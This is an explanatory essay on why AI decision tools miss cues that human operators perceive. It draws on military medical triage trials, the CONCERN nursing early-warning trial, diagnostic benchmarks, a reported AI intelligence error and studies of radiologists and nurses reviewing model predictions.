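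The target for the first phase was that professionals would prefer matched over unmatched software 60% of the time. For the second phase, the call lists both 80% and 85%. These targets are easy to mistake for results. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), a blog post by one of the contractors that built the software, describes DARPA as wanting to raise the share of decisions people delegate to AI from 60% in the first phase to 85%. But the call set the 60% figure before the research began, and it does not mention 60% of decisions going to AI.

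Published claims about the first phase are mostly general. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* states that its software matched human decision-makers on several attributes, did better than unmatched versions and earned higher trust ratings, but it gives no figures.

McVay, de Visser and colleagues, from the program's evaluation team led by another contractor, CACI, present more detailed results in the slides for *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. They tested 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. The slides don't name the program phase, but matching several attributes at once was a goal of the second. Each participant answered the probes, then saw decisions by software that was matched to them, unmatched or deliberately mismatched. When participants had to choose between matched and unmatched software, they picked the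 matched version 85% of the time.

The link between alignment and trust ratings was much weaker, with correlations of 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for several together, so alignment accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust. DARPA had aimed for 0.3 and then 0.5 on a related but stricter measure of agreement. The weak correlation is compatible with the forced-choice result, because even a slight preference can decide most head-to-head choices if people hold it consistently. The forced choice also doesn't show whether people would have let either piece of software treat casualties unsupervised.

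These are slides, not a peer-reviewed paper, and Kitware researchers who helped develop the steering method co-wrote them. They report trust and delegation, but not whether patients would have done better. Trust may not mean better care, because a medic who neglects a certain kind of injury may well trust software that neglects it too.

British medics took part in similar trials in October 2025, at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. According to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026 by Dstl, the UK's defence science laboratory, participants first made triage decisions at a desk and in virtual reality. They then reviewed the decisions of a "medic" whose priorities did or didn't match their own and said whether they would delegate to that medic. They learned only afterwards that it was AI. The attributes included merit, affiliation and the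 weight participants gave to the length and quality of a patient's remaining life. Dstl gives no trial results to support its suggestion that more confident delegation could allow medics to treat more people sooner.

### What a written scenario leaves out

In one of Hu and colleagues' scenarios, an ambulance has room for one patient. The crew has already loaded an armed robber when a colleague reports that the shop clerk the robber shot is inside, in equally serious condition. The model has to decide whether to swap them. On a real call, someone would have to go in and judge the clerk's condition from signs such as whether he was grey and sweaty or talking normally. The scenario gives that judgment to the model as "equally serious", so the model only has to decide who takes priority.

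This is a serious objection to treating such software as a copy of a medic's judgment. A written scenario contains only the cues its author thought to include, and the model receives all of them, so no cue is unrecorded. Software could match a medic's priorities perfectly and still miss what the medic would notice at the scene. It would also be unprepared for a case like the naked soldier unless a scenario's author had thought to include the bath.

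The omission was deliberate. DARPA ruled out research on sensing and perception, and specified that the software would receive each scenario's facts in a form it could process directly, so that failures of perception would not obscure the test of decision-making. That is a reasonable way to study priorities on their own. DARPA also asked the evaluators to blur or remove information to imitate imperfect awareness, but kept those experiments apart from the main evaluation.

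The program's best reply is a check in virtual reality, where medics could move among the casualties with fewer constraints. McVay and colleagues report that probe scores predicted medics' behavior there, including the order in which they treated patients, whom they evacuated and how they reacted to a threat. This suggests that the probes measure more about the medics than how they answer questionnaires. The slides don't include effect sizes, so the predictions could be strong or barely better than chance.

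Even a strong result would only partly answer the objection, because the check tested whether a medic's answers predict that medic's own behaviour, not whether the software could perceive what the medic perceived. The virtual casualties, too, show only the signs that a designer included.

### Turning expert judgment into written criteria

Developers can also ask experts to explain their reasoning and then write the explanations down as rules. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, did this for the evaluation of AI-generated text. They conducted several hundred hours of interviews using a technique adapted from Klein's work. Like the interviews with neonatal nurses, these started from concrete cases.

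The researchers turned recurring patterns in the answers into written standards. Other experts used these standards to label a set of examples, and the researchers adjusted an automated judge, built on a language model, to match those labels as closely as possible.

The method was tested on AI systems' answers about the news. For neutrality, agreement between experts was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The automated judge scored 0.86 against the experts' consensus on F1, which combines the share of relevant cases a judge finds with the share of its findings that are correct. On two measures of source quality, it scored 0.81 and 0.97. Language models without the experts' standards did much worse on source quality.

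Goldfarb and colleagues were assessing their own method. They measured agreement with experts, and the procedure favours judgments on which experts can agree. When raters kept disagreeing about a standard, the researchers often took the wording to be unclear and revised it. Some disagreements went to a larger group and, if necessary, a majority vote. An expert who noticed something real but couldn't explain it to the others might therefore have had little influence on the final standards. The automated judge read the same text as the experts, so the test didn't involve cues only a person could perceive.

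### Judgments that people can't put into words

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much of people's judgment such criteria miss. They collected 2.8 million texts from seven fields, including mathematics, journalism, law and fiction, along with evidence of how people had received them, such as prizes, peer-review acceptances and readers' votes. Nobody made these judgments for a researcher, so the difference Balagopalan and colleagues found between labelling and deciding doesn't affect them.

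For each of 42 tasks, the researchers compared three models that predicted which texts people preferred:

- One used only properties that a computer program can check, such as whether code passes its tests.
- One also used criteria that people can state in words, such as whether a paper compares its method with suitable alternatives. A language model scored each text on these.
- One also learned directly from the texts and people's preferences.

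If the model that learns from the texts predicts better than the one with stated criteria, people's preferences must follow some pattern that the criteria don't capture. The researchers may simply have failed to think of enough criteria, so they searched in rounds and checked how many criteria in the last round were new. If nearly all of them had come up before, few useful ones probably remained. Ecologists estimate animal populations similarly, from how often they recapture the same animals.

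Stated criteria captured at least 85% of predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, but 61% to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. Results also varied within fields, and for some mathematics tasks the criteria missed as much as 26%. The share they missed tended to be larger in fields where more people took part in the judgment.

Spangher and colleagues say only that they tested many competing explanations, not that they have shown this share to be tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that people have in common but struggle to express. The tasks also don't closely resemble an operator's work, since nobody was deciding within minutes about a person in front of them. Many of the judgments were matters of taste, such as which jokes are popular, whereas a nurse's warning can be factually right or wrong.

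Still, the study gives a reason to collect operators' decisions as well as their explanations. The model that learned from examples picked up patterns that the written criteria missed. A model made to put more emphasis on the stated criteria lost some of what it had learned about the unstated ones. A hospital system trained only on nurses' written rules could miss similar patterns.

But the model could learn the unstated patterns only because they were present in the texts. A judgment can be hard to explain even when the inputs contain everything it depends on. Greyness is the opposite case, because any nurse can describe it in a word but it isn't in the model's inputs.

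## Does giving the model more context close the gap?

The simplest way to tell a model about greyness is to add a tick-box to the chart. More generally, a hospital can collect new data through an extra field or a sensor such as a camera. It can also use material already on file, such as nurses' notes and X-rays, or let the system ask someone a question when it needs the answer.

### What a tick-box would do

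If the nurse never misjudged greyness, the box would solve the problem of the two wards, since the risks of 40% and 2% hold on both. The nurse with imperfect eyesight ticks the box for 70% of the grey patients and 10% of the others, and her ticks mean different things in the two places:

| Patients with normal vital signs | Risk learned on the original ward | True risk on the new ward |
|---|---|---|
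| Box ticked | 12% | 29% |
| Box not ticked | 2.7% | 5.8% |

Most of her ticks are mistakes on the original ward, where few patients are grey, but most are correct on the new ward. Recording a cue imperfectly therefore leaves part of the outcome shift in place.

The model's advice would still be useful to colleagues who see the score but haven't seen the patient. Because the ward's 10% threshold lies between 2.7% and 12%, the model would recommend a doctor for exactly the patients she ticked. She already knows who those patients are, so the advice wouldn't help her.

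A new field also has no past records, so the hospital has to wait for outcomes among patients with the box ticked. Estimating a 40% risk to within 10 percentage points takes about 92 grey patients. With ten suitable patients a day, reaching that number would take about five weeks on the new ward and about six months on the original ward.

### Reading worry from the chart

Nurses already leave traces of their worry in patient records. On a paper chart, a nurse could circle a value in red or put a coloured sheet at the front. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* points out that electronic records have nothing as noticeable, and that colleagues rarely look at the comments nurses type. CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs, or registered nurses) is a warning system designed to detect this worry from the timing and pattern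 of entries nurses already make, so they don't have to fill in a new field.

*Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2025) gives examples of the nursing behavior the system uses as signals. A nurse may check vital signs every two hours when the ward's policy requires a check only every six. She may hold back a scheduled dose of metoprolol, a drug that slows the heart, because the patient's pulse is around 60 instead of the usual 90 or so. The system also uses checks made at unusual times of day.

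Developers trained the model on 217,166 hospital stays between 2015 and 2019. Every hour, it uses the previous 24 hours of records to predict whether a patient will deteriorate in the next 24. Doctors and nurses see a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name, and can open it to see what produced the score.

Kamran and colleagues found that the first Epic sepsis model owed much of its apparent accuracy to patients whom staff already suspected of having sepsis. CONCERN deliberately relies on staff suspicion. That makes sense if nurses become worried hours before doctors act, because the score can then alert doctors to the nurses' concern, but it can do little for patients whose nurses have noticed nothing.

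### The CONCERN trial

In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) describe a test of the system in four hospitals in two health systems in the northeastern United States. They randomised whole units, because staff on one ward can't easily use a score for some patients and ignore it for others. Staff saw the score on 37 of the 74 units. The trial ran for a year in each health system, between October 2020 and October 2022. It excluded patients in palliative care and those with do-not-resuscitate orders.

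The analysis covered 33,024 stays with the score and 27,869 without it. For each patient, the researchers counted only the first bad event of the stay.

| Outcome | With the score | Without it | Adjusted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 | 265 | 0.64 |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.93 |
| Unexpected move to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.25 |
| Average stay | 157.9 hours | 172.7 hours | 0.91 |

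The ratio for deaths corresponds to a 36% lower risk at any given moment in the stay, with a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 47%. There was no clear difference in cardiac arrests or readmissions. The preprint reports that stays were 11.2% shorter, but its own ratio and averages both give 8.6%.

NEJM Journal Watch gives the death rates as 0.55% with the score and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. This comparison probably overstates the benefit, because only 9 of the 37 units with the score were intensive care units, compared with 12 of the 37 without it, and patients in intensive care are more likely to die. The adjusted ratio accounts for this difference and shows a smaller reduction.

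Another difficulty is that the analysis counted only the first event. If a patient moved unexpectedly to intensive care and died there the next day, it recorded a move and no death. Such moves were more common with the score, so the analysis may have left out some deaths. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, because with the score there were about 1.8 more moves to intensive care per 1,000 stays and 4.0 fewer deaths. Counting all deaths, whatever came before them, would be a more direct test.

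The trial is still some of the best evidence that added context can help patients, because it measured deaths and not just predictions. But it doesn't isolate the value of nurses' charting. Staff on the other units had no comparable score, so the trial can't show whether a score based on vital signs alone would have done as well. Staff who used the system were also trained on it through presentations, posters and pocket cards, and this training may have made them more alert to patients getting worse.

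### Would the signal survive a change in habits?

CONCERN depends on nurses charting more when they are worried, and the system could change how they chart. A nurse might stop making extra entries once the icon is red, or make more of them to get a doctor's attention. Rossetti explains that the original plan allowed a new version of the model every three months in case charting changed. After checking the model's performance in the first health system, the team decided no update was necessary and used the same version throughout.

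That is encouraging, and so is the timing of the trial. The model had learned from records from before the pandemic but was used during it, when hospitals were short of staff. However, the check came before the second health system had started, and a year is a short time for habits to change. Rossetti and colleagues also warn that nursing practice may differ in other countries.

The system monitors whether the amount of data for each input matches past amounts. This would catch a new policy that doubled the number of readings, but could miss a change in the reasons for them. Suppose the nurse on the new ward takes extra readings for the 250 patients in every 1,000 who worry her. A model that has learned this gives those patients a risk of 29% and everyone else 5.8%. Then the hospital requires extra readings for patients returning from a scan, also 250 in every 1,000, and the nurse no longer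 has time to take extra readings for the patients who worry her. If having a scan is unrelated to greyness, the true risk is now 11.5% for patients with and without extra readings. The number of readings hasn't changed, but an extra reading is no longer a sign that the nurse is worried.

### Handing over the case or asking about it

A language model can, at least in principle, generate questions about missing information. Many medical tests of these models don't measure this ability, because they provide a complete case for which someone has already selected the relevant symptoms and test results.

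*The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, an older opinion column in *Communications of the ACM*, explains why that decision might be the hard part. It draws on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that even experts who can state their rules can't say how they know when a rule is relevant. The column concludes that machines can't read the context they are used in. Researchers can check this with tests in which the model must obtain the information itself.

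Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models in clinical decision-making*, ran both kinds of test on the records of 2,400 patients with one of four abdominal conditions, such as appendicitis. In one version the model received all the information needed for a diagnosis. In the other it received the patient's history and had to request examinations, blood tests and scans. Three models built on Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, gave the right diagnosis this often:

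| Model | Complete case | Had to request information |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 58.8% | 45.5% |
| OASST | 67.8% | 54.9% |
| WizardLM | 65.1% | 53.9% |

Each model lost between 11 and 14 percentage points when it had to ask for information. Models also sometimes did better when the researchers withheld part of the record. The models are several generations old, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

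A 2025 benchmark gave a very different impression. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. The model starts with a short summary, then asks questions and orders tests, each with a price. A second language model holds the full case and reveals a finding only on request. OpenAI's o3, using a program that had it play a panel of doctors with different roles, reached 80% accuracy, or 85.5% when cost mattered less. The 21 practising physicians who tried the exercises averaged 20%.

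This is strong evidence against the view that software can't work out what to ask. The comparison with physicians is less fair, since they were generalists working on unusual cases without colleagues or reference material. The exercise is also easier than working on a ward, because the model holding the case gives clear answers, never forgets a symptom, and generates a plausible result if someone orders a test that the published case doesn't mention. It also leaves out visible signs, such as a patient looking grey, unless the text describes them.

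Real people are less reliable sources. Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford examined this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read a medical scenario and said what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all from 2024, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

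When the models received the scenarios directly, they identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right kind of care in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right kind of care in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Some participants left out important details, and others didn't follow a correct suggestion. Bean and colleagues also ran the test with simulated patients, but the simulations did not predict these failures. This is a reason to be cautious about any benchmark in which another model supplies the answers, including Microsoft's.

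The trial doesn't show how well current models do, and a newer one might generate better follow-up questions. The trial's participants were also members of the public. A nurse would probably give a fuller account of a patient, but she may not know which of her observations the system lacks. If it never prompts her to describe how the patient looks, she has to think to mention it.

### When a question is worth asking

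Asking about every patient takes time, so a system needs a rule for when to ask. One approach is to compare the cost of a question with the value of the better decisions it leads to. As before, suppose a doctor's visit costs C and a visit to a patient who is about to deteriorate is worth 10C. Suppose also that asking the nurse whether a patient looks grey costs 0.05C.

On the original ward, the model calls a doctor for nobody with normal vital signs. If it asked the nurse with imperfect eyesight about all 1,000 such patients and called for those she picked out, there would be 130 visits, about 16 of them to patients about to deteriorate. The value per patient would be

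$$\frac{15.9 \times 10C - 130C}{1{,}000} \approx 0.03C$$

This is less than the 0.05C cost of asking, so the system should not ask. For the new ward, the same calculation gives 465C per 1,000 patients, or about 0.47C each, which is about nine times the cost of asking. But a system that worked out its rule on the original ward would still not ask, because the vital signs look the same in both places. The missing cue makes the model's prediction wrong and also hides the reason to ask. The hospital could avoid this by having the system ask about a few patients chosen at random, even where asking seems not worthwhile.

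### A Chinese ship and a chatbot

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 2026) describes a case in which an AI system had plenty of context and still produced a dangerous mistake. An intelligence report that circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

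Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives a fuller account of CNN's findings. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined open sources with secret signals intelligence from government databases and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely, discovered the chatbot's mistake, and called off the operation.

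All of this comes from people CNN did not name, including the four who described the preparations. One of them called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the region, did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN, according to Ynetnews. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* refers to a near attack on the ship, but the other accounts describe a plan to board it.

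If the account is right, the chatbot had more to go on than the manifest alone, and it would be hard to argue that it simply needed more sources. What it may have lacked is a sense of how far to trust each source and whether the sources were independent. Suppose that one in 1,000 ships like this one carries nuclear components, and that a certain kind of report is 30 times as likely to appear when a ship does. One such report raises the probability to about 3%. Two independent reports give odds of

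$$\frac{1}{999} \times 30 \times 30 \approx 0.90$$

which is a probability of about 47%. But if the second report merely repeats the first, the probability is still 3%. A system that treats the two as independent becomes far too confident, and every further copy makes it worse. Nothing published shows that the chatbot made this particular mistake. It may simply have misread a word in the manifest.

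A database can record some information about a claim's reliability, such as where it came from, how old it is and whether anyone has confirmed it. A model given this information can learn that certain kinds of claims are often wrong. This works best when somebody later finds out which claims were true, as happens with blood tests, and less well for a rare claim about one ship. An experienced operator may also doubt a source for a reason the database has no field for. A nurse who sees a very low oxygen reading will check the clip on the patient's finger before she calls anyone, because it may have slipped off.

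The second use of AI made matters worse for the report's readers. Military decision-makers are used to trusting documents in the standard format, and this one apparently didn't make clear that a chatbot had identified the cargo, so they lacked that cue when judging the claim. A sentence naming the chatbot and listing its sources might have prompted an earlier check. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, intelligence experts told CNN that the US government has no single set of standards for verifying what such tools produce.

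### What added context costs

Added context can intrude on people's privacy. A nurse's comment about why a patient seems unwell may also mention a relative's drinking, and a camera that tracks a patient's colour also films visitors. CONCERN uses less personal material about patients, but the chart-entry times it uses also show how each nurse works. If nurses thought managers were using those times to compare them, they might chart differently, which would make the score less informative.

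Context also takes time to collect. CONCERN shows no score during the first 24 hours of a stay, so it can't help with a patient who is already grey on arrival. Asking the nurse a question takes seconds, but a scan can take hours. Microsoft's benchmark included the dollar cost of each test but not the time a patient waits for the result.

Finally, every new input is another thing that can change. Suppose that each input has a 2% chance per year of changing its meaning, perhaps because of new equipment or a new charting policy, and that these changes are independent. With ten inputs, the chance of at least one change in a year is

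$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18\%$$

and with 100 inputs it is 87%. Not every change will do harm, and a model with many inputs may depend little on any one of them. An input that the model relies on heavily, as it would on the tick-box, needs its own check. The hospital could occasionally ask two nurses to assess the same patients separately, which would show whether they still agree about who looks grey.

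## What happens when a human reviews the model's output?

A hospital that can't include a patient's greyness in the model's inputs can instead have the nurse look for it and check each prediction before anyone acts on it. In experiments, though, trained people often fail at combining two opinions about the same case, even though this looks like the simplest step.

### What a useful review requires

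An operator's review can improve on the model's prediction if four conditions hold:

- The operator has a cue that the model lacks.
- The operator knows that the model lacks it.
- The operator gives the right weight to both the cue and the prediction.
- The operator has the time and the authority to act.

On the nurse's new ward, 100 grey patients in every 1,000 with normal vital signs will deteriorate without treatment. With her imperfect eyesight, she notices greyness in 70 of them. Suppose she realises 80% of the time that the model's 3.9% takes no account of colour, then gives her own observation enough weight 80% of the time, and is free to call a doctor 90% of the time. The number of these patients she calls for is

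$$100 \times 0.70 \times 0.80 \times 0.80 \times 0.90 \approx 40$$

That is much better than the uncorrected model, which would call for none of them. But a nurse who never saw the prediction would have called for 63, so showing it to her prevents 23 calls.

Mistakes about what the model knows can also go the other way. Suppose the hospital adds the tick-box for greyness and retrains the model on the new ward, so that it predicts 29% for the patients she ticks. Her tick is about 3.1 times as common among patients who will deteriorate as among those who won't. If she forgets that the model already uses it and adjusts the 29% for what she saw, she multiplies the odds by 3.1 a second time:

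$$0.40 \times 3.1 \approx 1.24$$

Odds of 1.24 are a probability of about 55%, nearly twice the true risk.

### How human-AI combinations do on average

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. It tended to do better than people alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

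An average over so many tasks is a weak guide to how a nurse who can see the patient would perform. The comparison is also demanding, because a person working with an AI can do worse than the AI alone and still do better than they would without it. The experiments predate most AI systems now in use.

Many experiments of this kind also gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses 74 studies from a meta-analysis that reached a similarly pessimistic conclusion, and reports that most of them left out features that help people learn, such as telling participants how each case turned out. Studies that gave this feedback had somewhat better results. Explanations of the AI's output were associated with better results when participants also received feedback and with worse results when they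 didn't, perhaps because an explanation is hard to evaluate if you never find out whether it was right. The studies also differed in other ways, so these comparisons don't prove that feedback made the difference.

### Radiologists with an AI's second opinion

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested 227 professional radiologists in conditions that should have favoured human review. The radiologists assessed chest X-rays drawn from 324 past patients. The AI, trained on about 224,000 X-rays, received only the image. Radiologists could also get the patient's clinical history, including the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

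The task had four versions: the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's history, and with both. Every radiologist worked with and without the AI. Beforehand, they learned that the AI used only the image, looked at 50 examples of its output, and had to pass a comprehension test. They had no time limit. When they had the history, they therefore knew that the AI had not used it, and they had time to use it themselves.

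Most of these chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues compared each answer with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The main results cover two broad kinds of chest finding. Giving radiologists the patient's history brought their probabilities 4.0% closer to the specialists' pooled opinion. Giving them the AI's predictions made no significant difference on average, with or without the history.

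This is surprising because the AI agreed with the specialists better than 78% of the radiologists did. When the radiologists could see its predictions, the gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%, so they didn't ignore it. An ideal combination of its predictions with their own judgments would also have raised the AUROC to 0.88, from 0.85 for the AI alone.

Gains in some cases and losses in others cancel out in the average. Predictions helped when the AI gave a finding a very low probability and did harm when it gave a middling one. They also helped radiologists who would have been unsure on their own, and harmed the performance of those who would have been confident that nothing was wrong. More information would never lower the average performance of someone who combined it correctly.

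### Two errors in combining opinions

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation to the radiologists' answers:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b\,\log L + d\,\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

q is the radiologist's probability that the finding is present without the AI, and p is the probability with it. L, the strength of the AI's evidence, is how many times more likely the AI's prediction is when the finding is present than when it is absent. If the radiologist combines the AI's evidence with their own correctly, b and d are both 1, and L includes only what the AI adds to what the radiologist has already seen.

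One error was to give the AI too little weight. The estimate for d was 0.88, close to the correct value, but b was only 0.26. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of a finding at 50%, and the AI's prediction is ten times as likely if the finding is present as if it is absent. The radiologist should raise the probability to 91%, but a weight of 0.26 raises it to only 65%. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself.

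The other error was to treat the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same image the radiologist had seen. Suppose a finding occurs in 10% of X-rays. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and thinks there is a 30% chance of it. The AI processes the same shadow and also gives 30%. If it has detected nothing else, the estimate should stay at 30%. But a radiologist who treats the prediction as independent evidence will raise the estimate, because 30% is well above the usual 10%. Giving the AI full weight would raise it to 62%, and a weight of 0.26 would raise it to 38%.

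This explains how intermediate predictions can do harm. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it gave higher probabilities than those who didn't, although combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them. The example also shows that the two errors partly offset each other, because a radiologist who gives the AI little weight is less misled by counting the same shadow twice. Training people to trust an AI more could therefore make some of their decisions worse, unless they also learn how much its evidence overlaps with theirs. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these errors, most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone.

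The errors varied between people, and 48% of the radiologists did better on average with the AI. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalyzed the same data to find how they differed from the rest. Among radiologists who were equally accurate on their own, those whose confidence matched their accuracy gained more from the AI. This makes sense, because you need to know how often you are right to weigh another opinion against your own. But the difference was only about half a percentage point of accuracy for each standard deviation in how well confidence matched accuracy, and it was not significant in several of Martin's checks, including one limited to cases with a clinical history.

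The clinical history in this experiment was written down, so it was an easier cue to use than greyness. None of the radiologists met a patient. A nurse at the bedside has richer information, but she also has to combine it with a prediction, usually in less time.

### When the prediction misleads

The uncorrected model gives a reassuring output for every grey patient on the nurse's new ward. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, studied how misleading predictions affect people in her position. They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to review ten past intensive-care cases each and rate their concern about each patient on a scale up to 10. Participants worked without AI, with an AI estimate of the chance of an emergency, with notes that highlighted relevant data, or with both.

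*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that, compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better when the AI's predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

Performance can fall by more than 100% because it is measured by how well participants told emergencies from other cases. Suppose that without AI their average concern is 7 for emergencies and 4 for the rest, a gap of 3 points. If they do 100% worse, the gap disappears, and if they do 120% worse, they are slightly more worried about the patients who are safe than about the emergencies.

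The highlighted notes had little influence when participants could also see a prediction, even if the notes contradicted it. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the software showed the prediction as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away". A less prominent display might have had less effect, and the study can't separate the prediction's influence from the bar's.

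Misleading predictions led participants to misjudge cases that they handled easily without AI. The researchers think this happened because participants couldn't reliably tell when a prediction was wrong, and seeing it changed how they thought about the patient. This resembles automation bias, but the researchers deny that participants were lazy or had deliberately left the decision to the software.

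The radiologists in the earlier experiment gave the AI too little weight, while these participants seem to have given it too much. This could be because most participants in the nursing study were undergraduates, and because the headline figures come from the cases where the AI was at its best and worst. The participants also had only data on a screen, so the study doesn't show how easily a false reassurance would sway an experienced nurse looking at a grey patient.

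Averages can make such a tool look safer than it is. As a rough calculation, suppose that a good prediction improves performance by 60% and a misleading one worsens it by 108%, the midpoints of the two ranges. The tool then helps on average as long as it misleads people in fewer than 36% of cases:

$$\frac{60}{60 + 108} \approx 0.36$$

On the new ward, 25% of the patients with normal vital signs look grey. A hospital that checked only the model's average performance could approve it, even though the misleading predictions are all for the patients in most danger.

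### Reviewing unfamiliar cases

People might be more useful as reviewers when a model meets cases unlike its training data, since that is where it makes more mistakes. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested this with members of the public recruited online, 1,296 for each of three tasks. Two tasks were to predict from a defendant's record whether the person would break the terms of pretrial release or would reoffend. The researchers trained the models only on defendants above their mid-twenties, so younger ones were unfamiliar. The other task was to guess a person's profession from a short biography, with the shortest biographies as the unfamiliar cases. People and models working alone gave the right answer this often:

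| Task | Familiar cases: people | Familiar cases: model | Unfamiliar cases: people | Unfamiliar cases: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

On familiar cases, people with the model's help were less accurate than the model alone in all three tasks. On unfamiliar cases the difference was generally smaller, but people with help never did significantly better than the model. Interactive tools that let participants edit a defendant's details and see how the prediction changed didn't help either, although participants found the assistance more useful when they had these tools.

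The gap in the two court tasks narrowed mostly because the model got worse. Guessing would have been right half the time, and neither people nor the model did much better than that on young defendants. Encouragingly, participants in these tasks were less likely to agree with the model's wrong predictions when the defendant was unfamiliar.

The participants saw only the inputs that the model had. The experiment suggests that an unfamiliar case alone isn't enough to make human review valuable, but it doesn't test what happens when the reviewer also has a cue of her own, as the nurse does.

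### Fewer rejected alerts: learning or deference?

Experiments usually last hours or weeks. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed radiologists for up to five years after their health system introduced software that checks CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. When the software detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows an orange alert. The data cover 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists, and include years before the software arrived.

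In the first year, the radiologists rejected 30% of the software's positive findings. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then roughly levelled off. When the software found no clot, they diagnosed one anyway in 2% to 3% of cases throughout.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say that the fall could reflect learning or automation bias. Radiologists may have discovered that alerts they used to reject were often correct, or they may have stopped checking so carefully. Fear of liability for a missed clot could also have made them more reluctant to reject an alert. An invented example shows why the rejection rate can't settle the matter. Suppose that 85 of every 100 alerts are correct:

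| | Wrong alerts rejected (of 15) | Correct alerts rejected (of 85) | All rejections | Radiologists' mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 14 | 16 | 30 | 17 |
| Later, after learning | 12 | 0 | 12 | 3 |
| Later, after growing deferential | 4 | 8 | 12 | 19 |

A mistake here is accepting a wrong alert or rejecting a correct one. Learning cuts mistakes from 17 to 3, while deference raises them to 19, but the rejection rate is 12% in both cases.

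Patients' death rates stayed roughly the same after the software was introduced, which is reassuring but not very informative. The software raised an alert for about 11% of scans, so a fall of 18 percentage points in the share of alerts rejected affects the diagnosis in only about 2% of all scans. Even a serious effect on those patients would be hard to see in the overall death rate.

Follow-up scans provide more direct evidence. Among patients scanned again within 30 days of a rejected alert, the radiologist and the software agreed that 65% had no clot and 31% had one. This suggests that many of the rejections were right, but the percentages probably describe only a few dozen patients, and a clot can form or dissolve between scans.

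Second scans were also rare (3.8% of patients had one within 30 days), so radiologists can't have learned much from them. They may have heard about patients in other ways, but this is far from the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for good intuition.

The radiologists who disagreed with the software most, at the 95th percentile, rejected about 65% of its alerts at first. That share fell to about 30% by year two, then rose to about 50% by year five. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that some radiologists may have deferred too much and then returned to more independent judgment.

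The median radiologist's rejection rate fell from about 20% to zero. That doesn't necessarily mean complete deference, because the median radiologist read only about five scans a month and so would have seen roughly seven alerts a year. At that volume, someone who rejects one alert in ten would go a year without rejecting any almost half the time.

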